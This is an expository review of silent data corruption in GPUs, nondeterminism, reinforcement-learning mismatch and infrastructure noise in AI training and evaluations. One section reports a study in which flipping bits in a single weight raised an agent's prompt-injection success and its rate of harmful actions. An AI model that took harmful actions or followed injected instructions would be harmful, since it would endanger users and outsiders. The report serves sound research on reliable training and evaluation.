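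The incident rate also falls once a lab starts looking for faulty GPUs. AEGIS found 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second, as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs from its clusters. A company without such a detector would keep its faulty GPUs and would probably report fewer incidents.

### ByteDance's defective GPUs

Zheng and colleagues examined 23 GPUs with confirmed SDC from ByteDance's clusters. Ten had failed stress tests that used real training workloads. The other 13 were found only after they disrupted a training job.

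Only 25% of these faults at ByteDance appeared in testing before the GPUs went into service. Another 25% appeared in the first two months of use, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made more of them over time. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. A lab therefore can't test its GPUs once and trust them for the rest of a long run.

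The errors also depended on the data. The team ran matrix multiplications on three of the GPUs with numbers of different sizes. In one common format, two GPUs gave wrong answers across the whole range, and the third did so only for certain ranges of values. The third GPU's errors were also less than a thousandth, so later calculations could easily absorb them. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts on the defective GPUs all looked normal.

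This explains why standard tests do so badly. The manufacturer's diagnostic tools caught 30% of ByteDance's defective GPUs, and a stress test called GPU-Burn caught 20%. According to Zheng and colleagues, such tests miss more than 60% of defective devices. In Lei and colleagues' study, the manufacturer's tests found two of eight faulty machines. An earlier ByteDance paper had put the detection rate at about 70%, but these eight machines had all passed strict testing before they entered service, which had already removed those with easily detected faults.

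A workload that can expose a fault may not do so on the first attempt. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. Across the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues confirmed as defective, the share of replays that produced an error ranged from one in 100 million to 100%.

ByteDance engineers investigated a training run after its loss suddenly jumped. They restarted it from the same checkpoint, and the loss jumped again in a similar way, which looked like a bug or unstable training. But the third and fourth attempts ran normally. In ten attempts on the same cluster, the fifth, sixth, eighth and ninth also had jumps, at completely different steps from the earlier ones. A bug would normally cause jumps at the same step each time, so the engineers stopped the job, took the suspect machines offline and confirmed that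 one GPU was defective.

Ten attempts are expensive, and engineers often don't consider the hardware until they have ruled out everything else. Zheng and colleagues report that staff could spend days or weeks looking for software bugs that didn't exist. Labs lose this time and money even if the corruption doesn't harm the model.

Checkpoints make the problem worse because a job with a faulty GPU keeps saving them. The team estimates that if the GPU causes a visible error in one step out of 10,000, ten or more corrupted checkpoints may accumulate before anyone notices. Engineers may not know when the first error occurred, so they can't be sure which checkpoints are clean, and a lab that keeps only its most recent checkpoints may have no clean ones left. By the team's estimate, finding such a GPU with ByteDance's earlier replay method would take about three times as much computing as training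 the model.

### How detectors find it

The easiest way to detect corruption is to watch the loss and the size of the gradient, which every lab does anyway, but it isn't very effective. In ByteDance's records, these signals covered 25% of the defective GPUs. When the engineers injected errors, the loss revealed 16% of them, after an average delay of 127 steps.

**Checksums** test the arithmetic directly. Take a small matrix multiplication:

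| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| A, row 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, row 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B, row 1 | 5 | 6 |
| B, row 2 | 7 | 8 |
| AB, row 1 | 19 | 22 |
| AB, row 2 | 43 | 50 |

The rows of AB add up to 41 and 93. Multiplying A by the row sums of B, which are 11 and 15, gives the same two numbers: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a flipped bit turns the 50 in AB into 54, the second row adds up to 97 instead of 93. For matrices with n rows and columns, computing AB takes about n³ operations and the shortcut only about n², so the check adds little computation when n is in the thousands.

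In practice, rounding makes this check less reliable. Bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits, so the two sums differ slightly even on a healthy GPU, and that difference can hide a real error. A GPU's matrix unit adds up products in a more precise 32-bit format and rounds only at the end, so Lei and colleagues designed AEGIS to take its checksum before the rounding. In tests with injected errors, checksums taken after rounding were as reliable only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

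AEGIS also checks calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, many training programs discard activations after the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. If the program is set up to add numbers in a fixed order, both results should be identical to the last bit. AEGIS condenses each result into a short fingerprint and compares the two. A mismatch means one of the calculations was wrong. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents, partly because it covers more kinds of calculation than checksums do.

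A mismatched checksum could still be a rounding error, so AEGIS separates noticing a problem from confirming it:

1. During training, it calculates checksums for a sample of the matrix multiplications.
2. If a discrepancy is unusually large compared with recent ones, it saves the small part of the calculation that looks most suspicious and lets training continue.
3. When the GPU would otherwise be idle, for example while it waits for another stage of the pipeline, it repeats that part and compares the results bit by bit.
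4. If they differ, it reports the GPU, so that engineers can remove it and return to an earlier checkpoint.

In production this slowed training by 0.86%, whereas checking every large matrix multiplication would have slowed it by about 2.4%. Over the 54 days that Meta reported on for Llama 3, a 0.86% slowdown would have come to about 180,000 GPU-hours, nearly three times what it would take to train the filtered and unfiltered models in an experiment like *Deep Ignorance*. But a single corrupted stretch of training could easily waste more GPU-hours than that.

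AEGIS also caught a software bug in which the training program wrote data to the wrong place in memory, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove that the hardware is at fault.

**Deterministic replay** reruns a computation under conditions that should give identical bits. Google compares checksums from each device during a replay, which identifies the faulty chip within minutes. On its earlier runs, finding the chip could take many hours, and engineers then had to roll back and repeat many possibly corrupted steps.

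ByteDance's replay system, SDCHunter, starts after engineers notice something suspicious. It divides the copies of the model into two halves, gives both the same data and compares fingerprints of the numbers that pass between pipeline stages. If the halves disagree and it isn't clear which is right, a third group of healthy machines breaks the tie. Within an hour, training can resume without the suspect group while engineers compare its calculations layer by layer to find the faulty GPU. Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter has identified 40 defective GPUs. It requires the whole training run to be deterministic, which ByteDance achieves with almost no loss of speed.

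*SCOUT* avoids that requirement by replaying one layer at a time, on copied data, between training steps. For a model with 80 layers, each replay takes roughly an eightieth of the time of a step. However, the replay would miss a fault that affects only some other calculation.

When Zheng and colleagues recorded detailed results on two of their defective GPUs, the error rates fell, probably because the recording changed the timing of the calculations. Checking every operation would also have made training nearly eight times slower. Detectors therefore have to add little computation, so that they don't slow training too much or change the errors they are meant to catch.

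### What corruption does to the weights

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on real faults. The researchers borrowed 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn because of silent data corruption, and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data, with software that gave identical results on any two healthy machines, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

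The main experiment involved training a model patterned on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The loss on every faulty machine was nearly identical to that on its healthy partner, but their weights moved steadily apart. One faulty machine made no errors until about step 450, after which its weights drifted away as well.

The weights drifted at similar speeds on most of the machines, even though some machines made errors far more often than others. In any single step, the errors changed the gradient by at most 5.1%. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors only start the drift. Once an error makes the two models slightly different, they compute different gradients, and further training widens the gap.

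Changing the random order of the training data has much the same effect, and nobody considers the resulting model damaged. Ma and colleagues compared the two by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, an existing model with 7 billion weights, on sets of multiple-choice questions. SDC usually changed no more answers than a reshuffle did. On one set, training on a healthy machine with a different data order changed 6.7% of the answers, while most of the faulty machines that made any difference changed between 4.5% and 6.2%. Accuracy was about the same.

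The exception was a jump in the loss during fine-tuning on three machines. On two of them, training had time to recover, but on the third the jump came near the end, and the finished model got every question wrong. An evaluation would catch that immediately, but the result suggests that errors late in training are more dangerous, since fewer correct steps remain to repair the damage.

Faulty machines are scarce, and researchers can't choose where their errors occur. Most other studies therefore inject errors into healthy hardware. Sizes in the table are numbers of weights.

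| Study | Faults | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Real, on 15 machines | About 8 billion; 7 billion for fine-tuning | Weights drift while the loss stays nearly the same |
| Tyagi and colleagues | Injected, based on simulated H100 circuits | 124 million and 355 million | Most runs are unharmed, but some score worse despite a normal loss |
| Xia and colleagues | Injected, random bit flips | 124 million and 135 million; 0.6 and 1 billion for testing protection | Errors in attention's queries and keys have the most lasting effect |
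| Altenbernd and colleagues | Injected into matrix multiplications | 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion | The backward pass is the most sensitive |

Xia and colleagues compared the effects of errors in different parts of a language model. In the attention layers, each token has a query, a key and a value. The model matches queries against keys to decide which earlier tokens are relevant, then combines those tokens' values. Corrupting the values made the loss jump and then mostly recover. Corrupting the queries and keys barely changed the loss at the time, but by the end of the run the loss was further from normal than after errors almost anywhere else in the forward pass.

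A plausible reason is that attention converts its matching scores into proportions that add up to one. A wildly wrong score therefore can't produce an abnormally large output for a monitor to catch, but it can make the model attend to the wrong tokens and learn from them.

Xia and colleagues could see the final damage in the loss only because they had a fault-free run to compare it with. A lab training a large model has no such run, so it can't tell from the loss curve if its final loss is 0.01 higher than it would have been on healthy chips.

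Altenbernd and colleagues found that errors in the forward pass had little lasting effect, which seems to contradict Xia and colleagues, but the two results may be compatible. Altenbernd and colleagues corrupted calculations in a small part of one GPU, while Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time. Xia and colleagues could also detect much smaller effects, because their healthy runs differed from one another by less than 0.0005 in loss, compared with about 0.006 for Altenbernd and colleagues.

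Both teams found ways to limit the damage. Altenbernd and colleagues repeated any step in which the weights changed by a suspicious amount. This brought the final loss back to normal and slowed training by about 1%. Without these repeats, each injected fault set the model back by about 30 to 40 steps. Xia and colleagues calculated the queries and keys twice and added checks elsewhere, which added 1.7% to 6.8% overhead.

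Tyagi and colleagues come closest to showing that faults can harm a model without affecting its loss much. Of 7,664 training runs with injected faults, 57% to 76% finished with a normal loss, depending on the number format. Faults that struck in 1% of steps or fewer had no measurable effect. But when the team tested some of its 355-million-weight models on reading comprehension and on working out what pronouns refer to, models from a group with nearly normal loss scored below the fault-free ones. A different data order can also change test scores, so only repeated fault-free runs would show how much of the drop came from the faults.

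All the injection studies use far more errors than a real cluster would produce, mainly because the researchers couldn't wait months for rare events. They may also use the wrong kind of errors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly relied on hypothetical patterns, and that real patterns in data-centre GPUs are still poorly understood. On one of ByteDance's faulty GPUs, the errors came in groups of four neighbouring numbers at regular intervals, unlike random bit flips. Tyagi and colleagues took their patterns from simulated circuits for this reason.

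### Whether safety behaviour could change while the loss looks normal

A normal loss is weak evidence that a model's safety behaviour is intact, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. If one token in 10,000 depends on whether the model refuses a dangerous request, and corruption doubles the loss on those tokens from 2 to 4, the average loss rises by only 0.0002. Healthy repeats of the same run differed by more than that in the experiments by Xia and colleagues.

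The four studies of corrupted training measured loss, weights and performance on ordinary tasks. None tested refusals, deception or any other safety behaviour, so it is an open question whether SDC during training can weaken a model's safety behaviour without affecting its loss.

The closest direct test used finished models. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight, then ran the model as an agent, with a new random fault for each run. They chose two bits because memory protection normally corrects a single flipped bit.

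One test by Rubey and colleagues puts the agent in situations where it could choose to do something harmful. Qwen3.6-27B took harmful actions in 33.3% of normal runs and 42.2% of runs with faults. In two other models, the rate was slightly lower with faults, falling from 5.6% to 3.4% and from 5.6% to 4.5%. The percentages would fit about 54 normal and 90 faulty runs per model. If those were the sample sizes, a nine-point gap would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The researchers call for more rigorous statistics.

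They also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Averaged over many random faults, the attacks succeeded about as often as before. But they then took one fault that had let an attack through and ran the model with that fault on the whole test. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31%, and on tasks involving the messaging app Slack, 92% of the time, up from 57%. The model completed 58% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 56% before.

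This is the most worrying result, because it shows that a tiny change to one weight can make a model much easier to attack without making it any less useful. It provides little evidence about how common such changes are, because the researchers picked that fault for having already caused a failure, and the averages suggest that most faults are very different.

*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) similarly argues that noise in the weights, hardware faults and other generic disturbances may be enough to weaken a model's safety behaviour. Like Rubey and colleagues, it considers changes to a model after its safety training.

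Corruption during training differs in ways that could make it less or more harmful. Later steps may repair the damage, as they did on two of the three machines where the loss jumped. Safety training also usually comes after most of the GPU-hours have been used. If it took 100,000 GPU-hours, ByteDance's rate would imply about a 5% chance of an incident. But an error near the end leaves few steps for recovery. And a GPU that repeatedly makes the same kind of error might push the weights in a consistent direction, which a random reshuffle of the data wouldn't do.

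A modest extension of Ma and colleagues' experiment would test this directly. Researchers could give the same model the same safety training on healthy and faulty machines, repeat it on healthy machines with several different data orders, and compare how often each version refuses dangerous requests. If refusal rates varied more across the faulty machines than across the data orders, SDC would be a safety problem in its own right. The computing would cost little, since a model with 7 billion weights would be large enough. Faulty machines would be harder to get, because Ma and colleagues had theirs only until the cloud company repaired them and put them back into service.

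## What it takes to repeat a training run or an experiment

Most clusters don't give identical results when a researcher repeats a run, unlike the healthy machines in Ma and colleagues' experiment. Whether that matters depends on what the researcher means by repeating a run.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Bitwise reproducibility means getting the same numbers, to the last bit, from a repeated run. Statistical replication means reaching the same conclusion from repeated runs whose numbers differ by chance. Whether outsiders can repeat the work at all is a separate question.

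A run can be repeatable and still be wrong. Rerunning the SmolLM3 program with the same settings before Hugging Face fixed its seed bug would have produced the same flawed model, bit for bit. Hardware faults can also be repeatable. Zheng and colleagues found defective GPUs that produced an error on every replay. If such a GPU makes the same error each time, repeating the run on it will appear to confirm the wrong result.

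When Xia and colleagues repeated their fault-free runs, two runs of the same model differed in loss by about 0.009 at one point, but no two finished more than 0.0005 apart. That variation is small enough to check a claim that some change lowers the loss by 0.05, but too large to check a claim that it lowers the loss by 0.0003.

Testing a scientific claim requires statistical replication rather than the exact repeats that engineers need to find faults. If a lab reports that removing certain documents keeps a model from learning something dangerous, the useful check is to train more models with and without those documents.

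Outsiders often can't repeat a training run or an experiment because labs keep their data and code secret. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) tries to define an AI equivalent of the "reproducible build", which lets anyone compile published source code and get an identical program. For a large model, publishing the data and code wouldn't be enough. Repeating SmolLM3's main training run would cost an outsider between $410,000 and $830,000 at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, and a different type of GPU would probably produce a model that isn't bit-for-bit identical. In practice, most outsiders can hope only for statistical replication, often on a smaller model.

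### Where the differences come from

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

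Real chips keep more digits but add far more numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and getting 102 different totals.

The order in which numbers are added can change during training. Within a GPU, some operations let each core add its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on which cores finish first. Between GPUs, the communication software combines gradients in a way that depends on the state of the network. If a network card fails or a link slows down, the software may switch to another method that adds the gradients in a different order. Zheng and colleagues ran one training configuration over five network layouts, and the loss differed between layouts.

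Changing the number of machines changes a run's results, because the training program then divides the work differently. Zheng and colleagues found that losses differed more between healthy runs on 64 and 128 GPUs than between healthy and faulty runs on 64 GPUs. A lab that restarts a job on fewer machines could therefore mistake the effect of the change for a fault, or miss a fault because of it. Exact repetition is even harder with elastic training, in which the number of chips changes during the run. To reproduce a run like Gemini 2.5's, Google would have to remove the same chips at the same steps.

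A job that loses its place in the training data when it restarts may see the data in a different order, which changes the experiment itself, much as a new random seed would. The other differences begin as rounding errors, but these can also grow until the models clearly differ, much as the effects of hardware errors did for Ma and colleagues.

People also make a training run harder to repeat when they change the program partway through. Wan and colleagues show ten days of a training job on 1,000 GPUs in which infrastructure failures and changes to the training method split the job into 28 separate runs. Anyone repeating it exactly would need every version of the program and the step at which each one took over.

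### What determinism costs in training

Zheng and colleagues report that deterministic training at ByteDance cut debugging time by 70% and changed the time per step by less than 0.01%, which is less than about eight minutes over a 54-day run. These figures contradict the common objection that bitwise reproducibility makes training too slow.

ByteDance switches on every deterministic option in its software and stops the software from choosing among GPU routines while the job runs. It also fixes how the GPUs combine their gradients and records the order of their messages so a replay can follow it. The data order is still random, but the system can regenerate it. ByteDance keeps these settings on during normal training because a replay under other settings might not reproduce the original problem.

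The 0.01% doesn't include the engineers' work. ByteDance had to rewrite some routines by hand, including those for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. The 70% is also hard to interpret because Zheng and colleagues report it as a ratio, without hours. Teams that rely on standard software may need more compute. Thinking Machines Lab mentions one widely used routine for the backward pass of attention that avoids order-dependent additions but does 40% more arithmetic. Still, if finding a fault can take weeks, a large lab could quickly make up the time spent rewriting a few routines.

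### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Determinism adds much more computing overhead when a finished model generates text. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

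All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

A model can respond differently to the same request because the number of other requests the server is handling varies. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and its GPU routines split up their sums differently depending on the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If there is only one sum, the GPU divides it between two processors, which compute (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four sums, each processor takes whole sums and adds the numbers from left to right. Because of rounding, the two methods can give slightly different results, which is enough to change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

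Once one token differs, everything after it can change too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to a Llama model, first one at a time and then under a normal load. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

To fix this, Thinking Machines Lab wrote **batch-invariant** routines, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But the routines can no longer use the fastest method for each batch size, and several teams have measured the slowdown. The table shows their results as the extra time needed for the same output.

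| Who measured it | Task | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Training at ByteDance | Less than 0.01% |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 short answers from a model with 8 billion weights | 62% |
| LMSYS | 256 answers of various lengths from the same model | 34% on average |
| Gond and colleagues | 11 simultaneous requests, one of which needs determinism | 124% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Larger models under several workloads | Up to 285% |

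The third row comes from LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a popular program for running models. The models, hardware and workloads differ between rows, so the rows don't show a trend. The conversion matters because people report these slowdowns in different units. Thinking Machines Lab's time rose from 26 to 42 seconds, a 62% increase in time but a 38% fall in throughput, the amount of text generated per second. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports the increase in time as a 61.5% throughput cost.

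Newer designs try to avoid most of the slowdown. Gond and colleagues' system generates text with the ordinary fast routines, then checks it in fixed-size blocks so that the check always adds numbers in the same order. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. More than half of the requests never need this rollback, and requests that don't need determinism skip the check. A lab could make its safety evaluations deterministic with less slowdown for its other users.

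Zhao and colleagues also keep the fast routines, but pad every batch with dummy entries to the same size. In one test, generating a token took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant routines and 32.6 with this method. Results are guaranteed to repeat only with the same hardware, software and division of the model among GPUs, so the method wouldn't help an outsider with different machines.

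Some developers have kept batch invariance and made it faster. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic, batch-invariant routines for pretraining, later training and text generation, with "minimal" overhead. *Detent* (2026) keeps several batch-invariant routines available and chooses among them independently of the batch, aiming to run at nearly normal speed.

Generating answers took about 80% of the resources in Beam's reinforcement learning, so making generation 34% slower would have increased the computing for the whole job by about 27%. LMSYS showed that reinforcement learning can be repeated exactly, with two independent runs that produced identical curves. But its 2025 version didn't yet support mixture-of-experts models and needed further work to split a layer across more than two GPUs.

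### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

In reinforcement learning, small numerical differences can ruin a run. Most labs use two programs with the same weights. A fast inference engine, the sampler, generates answers, and a separate trainer calculates how to change the weights. Many algorithms assume that the answers come from the trainer's version of the model, but the two programs round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens.

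The usual correction, importance sampling, multiplies each token's contribution to the gradient by

k = (trainer's probability) / (sampler's probability)

One way to correct for differences between the trainer and the sampler is to weight each token by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the sampler gave it 0.2, the token gets a weight of 1.5. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems without this correction, the model's reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly with the correction, and also without it once the trainer and sampler produced bitwise identical results.

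*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of this mismatch by comparing vLLM, a standard sampler, with VeXact, a new sampler that matches the trainer to the last bit. With vLLM, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights improved until about step 280 and then got worse, and its reward on test problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same model kept improving and reached 0.534.

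The two programs disagreed very little on average, but for a few tokens one program's probability was up to about 2.7 times the other's. In another experiment with a smaller model, a standard measure of how far the model had moved between updates stayed close to normal for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show how this affects the correction. If p is the trainer's probability for a token and ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for it, then

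k = p + (1 − p)e^ε

With ε = 1, a token with p = 0.5 counts 1.86 times, while one with p = 0.99 counts only 1.02 times. In the mixture-of-experts model the team measured, ε was occasionally so large that a few tokens could dominate the gradient. They therefore limit k to 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a constant they choose, which allows larger corrections for tokens the model was less sure of. This limit gave the best average score on five mathematics tests for all three models they tried, but it leaves some of the mismatch uncorrected.

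The sampler can also fall behind the trainer, because many systems save time by letting it keep generating answers with old weights while the trainer continues to update. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) separate this lag from the rounding difference by computing the probability the trainer would have given each token with the old weights. The rounding difference stays roughly constant during training, while the lag grows with every update. One correction matched ordinary training when the sampler used low-precision numbers, with 46.5% accuracy on number puzzles, but reached only 12.2% when the sampler used old weights.

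Li and colleagues judge each method by comparing its models' distance from ordinary ones with the distance between two independent ordinary runs. This standard is sensible because it allows for chance, but it doesn't guarantee equal performance. With old weights, their own method stayed within twice the distance between ordinary runs on a small model, yet the model solved only 31.7% of the puzzles.

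*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) points out that training finds the best weights for the trainer, while users get their answers from the inference engine. Corrections don't solve this problem, which requires the two systems' numbers to match. The paper proposes using FP16, a 16-bit format with more digits than bfloat16, to reduce the rounding difference. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes using one engine and one set of weights for both training and inference. This leaves only small numerical differences, but answers generated ahead of training still come from an older version of the model.

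These experiments mostly used mathematics problems and puzzles, where a program can check the answer. Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. A mismatch could disrupt that training too, but none of these experiments measured whether it does.

### How many runs an ablation needs

Suppose a lab trains n models on its full data and n more without a suspect dataset, then compares how often the two groups refuse dangerous requests. The models within a group will differ because each starts from a different random seed. Let s be the standard deviation of the refusal rate across seeds, and e the true change in that rate from removing the dataset.

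The average of each group has a variance of s²/n, so the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For that, e must be about 2.8 times this standard deviation (1.96 for the false alarms plus 0.84 for the 80%). Solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.8² × (s/e)² ≈ 16(s/e)²

The table applies this to two experiments from the earlier cost estimates: Hugging Face's standard small ablation and a training run for a model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*.

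| True effect | Runs per group | Total for small ablations (290 GPU-hours each) | Total for large ones (32,000 GPU-hours each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the spread (e = 2s) | 4 | 2,300 | 256,000 |
| Equal to the spread (e = s) | 16 | 9,300 | 1.0 million |
| Half the spread (e = s/2) | 63 | 37,000 | 4.0 million |

At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the most expensive of these would cost $6 million to $12 million. The formula also assumes that researchers already know s. If they have to estimate s from the same runs, an ordinary t-test needs 6, 17 and 64 runs per group.

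Bitwise reproducibility doesn't reduce the number of runs an experiment needs, because sixteen exact repeats with one seed give the same result and count as a single run. It does ensure that a difference between two runs comes from the seed or the dataset and not from the network.

The hardest number to find is s. Xia and colleagues measured the spread in loss between repeated runs, and Li and colleagues measured how much the resulting models' token probabilities differed. Neither team measured refusals, deception or dangerous knowledge, so safety researchers can't take s from their results. The closest evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who found that a new data order changed some of a model's answers but barely affected its accuracy. If the same is true of refusals, two models could refuse equally often but answer different dangerous requests.

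The test also adds to the measured spread. If a model refuses 90% of the time and the test has 100 independent prompts, chance alone gives the measured refusal rate a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If differences between seeds add another 3 points, the variance is twice what the seeds alone would produce, so twice as many runs are needed. With 1,000 prompts, the test would add only about 10% to the number of runs. Writing more prompts is usually much cheaper than training more models.

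Many ablations have only one run per group. Setting n to 1 in the formula gives e = 4s, so a single pair of runs can reliably detect only effects of about four times the spread between seeds or more. A single pair also gives no estimate of that spread. If models trained with and without a dataset behave alike, the dataset could still have an effect of almost three times the spread, so one pair is poor evidence that removing it does nothing.

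One run can still provide a counterexample. If a lab removes every document about a dangerous technique and the model learns the technique anyway, removal doesn't always work. A lab that can't repeat the ablation could repeat only the baseline. With five baseline runs and one ablation, a difference of about three times the spread measured across the baseline runs would be significant at the 5% level, assuming the ablation doesn't change the spread.

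The VeXact experiments show why the size of an effect matters when there are few runs. The comparison on the model with 30 billion weights used one seed, and a comparison on a smaller model used three. VeXact kept training stable each time. If the choice of sampler made no difference, VeXact would still come out ahead all three times with a probability of one in eight, so the count alone is weak evidence. The gap between the runs is more convincing. With the first seed, the smaller model's training reward stayed around 0.93 under VeXact but eventually fell almost to zero under one of the two standard setups.

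## Safety evaluations on faulty or mismatched infrastructure

Retesting a finished model costs far less than retraining it. But many safety tests now run the model as an agent that uses tools over many steps, and each of these tests needs its own small computer system. A fault in that system can change the score even though the model is the same.

### What an agent evaluation runs on

Suppose a model must repair a broken program as part of a test. The evaluation harness starts a container, an isolated environment with its own files and a limited share of a machine's memory and processors. The harness then sends the task to the model server, which runs the model on accelerators and returns a command. The harness executes the command in the container and sends back the output, and the cycle repeats until the model stops or time runs out. Then a grader, usually another program, inspects the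 result.

A fault in any of these parts can look like something the model did.

| Part | Fault | What the record seems to show |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Outside software that the task needs has changed | The model can't get its code to run |
| Memory limit | A brief spike in memory use kills the program | The model's solution crashes |
| Time limit | A busy machine or server uses up the time | The model is too slow |
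| Network, closed by mistake | A download fails | The model abandons a sensible approach |
| Network, open by mistake | The model finds the answer online or reaches real systems | The model solves the task, or attacks outsiders on purpose |
| Model server | A bug garbles some of the output | The model makes careless mistakes |
| Grader | It checks for something the instructions didn't mention | The model's answer is wrong |

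As in training, some of these failures are explicit and others are implicit. The harness can log an infrastructure error when a machine kills a container. But if a slow download leads the model to try a worse method, it looks in the log as if the model simply chose badly.

### When failure doesn't mean inability

Before releasing a model, a lab may test whether the model could break into a computer network or help someone make a weapon. If the model fails these tests, the lab may decide that it needs fewer safeguards. An infrastructure error that is scored as a failure therefore makes the model look safer than it is. On a test of useful skills, the same error would make the lab's product look worse, so its staff would have a reason to track it down.

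Repeating the test protects only against random faults. If 5.8% of attempts crash at random, the chance that five attempts at the same task all crash is 0.058⁵, or less than one in a million. But if the container has too little memory for any workable solution, every attempt will fail.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, had lasting faults like this. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the tasks. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped with the benchmark, said eight of them had processor, memory or time limits too tight for even the reference solutions to finish reliably. Several tasks had never been solved by any model, but the Terminal-Bench team (2026) reported that none remained unsolved after the repairs.

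The repairs raised scores by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents but hardly changed their order (the rank correlation was 0.958). A stable ranking is good enough for choosing between products, but a safety evaluator usually needs to know whether a model has reached an absolute level of ability. A fault that lowers every model's score can hide the fact that a model has reached that level, without changing the ranking.

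Evaluators can also mistake a refusal for inability. The Terminal-Bench team found that most of the remaining errors in a later version, Terminal-Bench 4.0, were refusals or answers that exceeded the length limit. To keep refusals from hiding what a model can do, developers often remove some safeguards before they test for dangerous abilities. This makes the test more accurate, but it also makes the test environment more dangerous if something goes wrong.

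### One model under six resource settings

*Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that measured how much the environment affects evaluation results. Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and infrastructure errors were affecting up to 6% of tasks.

The cause was how Anthropic had set the containers' memory limits. Container software has two memory settings, the amount it guarantees and the amount at which it kills the container. Terminal-Bench recommended one figure per task, and Anthropic had used it for both settings. The software therefore immediately killed any container that briefly needed slightly more memory, even if the task would otherwise have succeeded. The leaderboard's own system allowed such brief overruns.

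Anthropic then ran the same model, harness and tasks under six settings, from a strictly enforced limit to no limit. Segato gives error rates for three of them.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference from the baseline (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | About 6 points above the baseline (p < 0.01) |

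Tripling the limit prevented most of the crashes but turned few of them into successes, because most attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by nearly 4 points. Even if every avoided error became a success, more than half of that gain must have come from attempts that had previously looked like ordinary failures.

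With more memory, models could use methods that a tighter limit had ruled out. In one task, some models begin by installing a standard collection of data-science packages, which under a tight limit uses up the memory before the real work starts. A model that writes the mathematics itself with basic tools avoids this problem, so the choice of limit can favour one model over another.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems that need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of the problems ten times each, and quintupling the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

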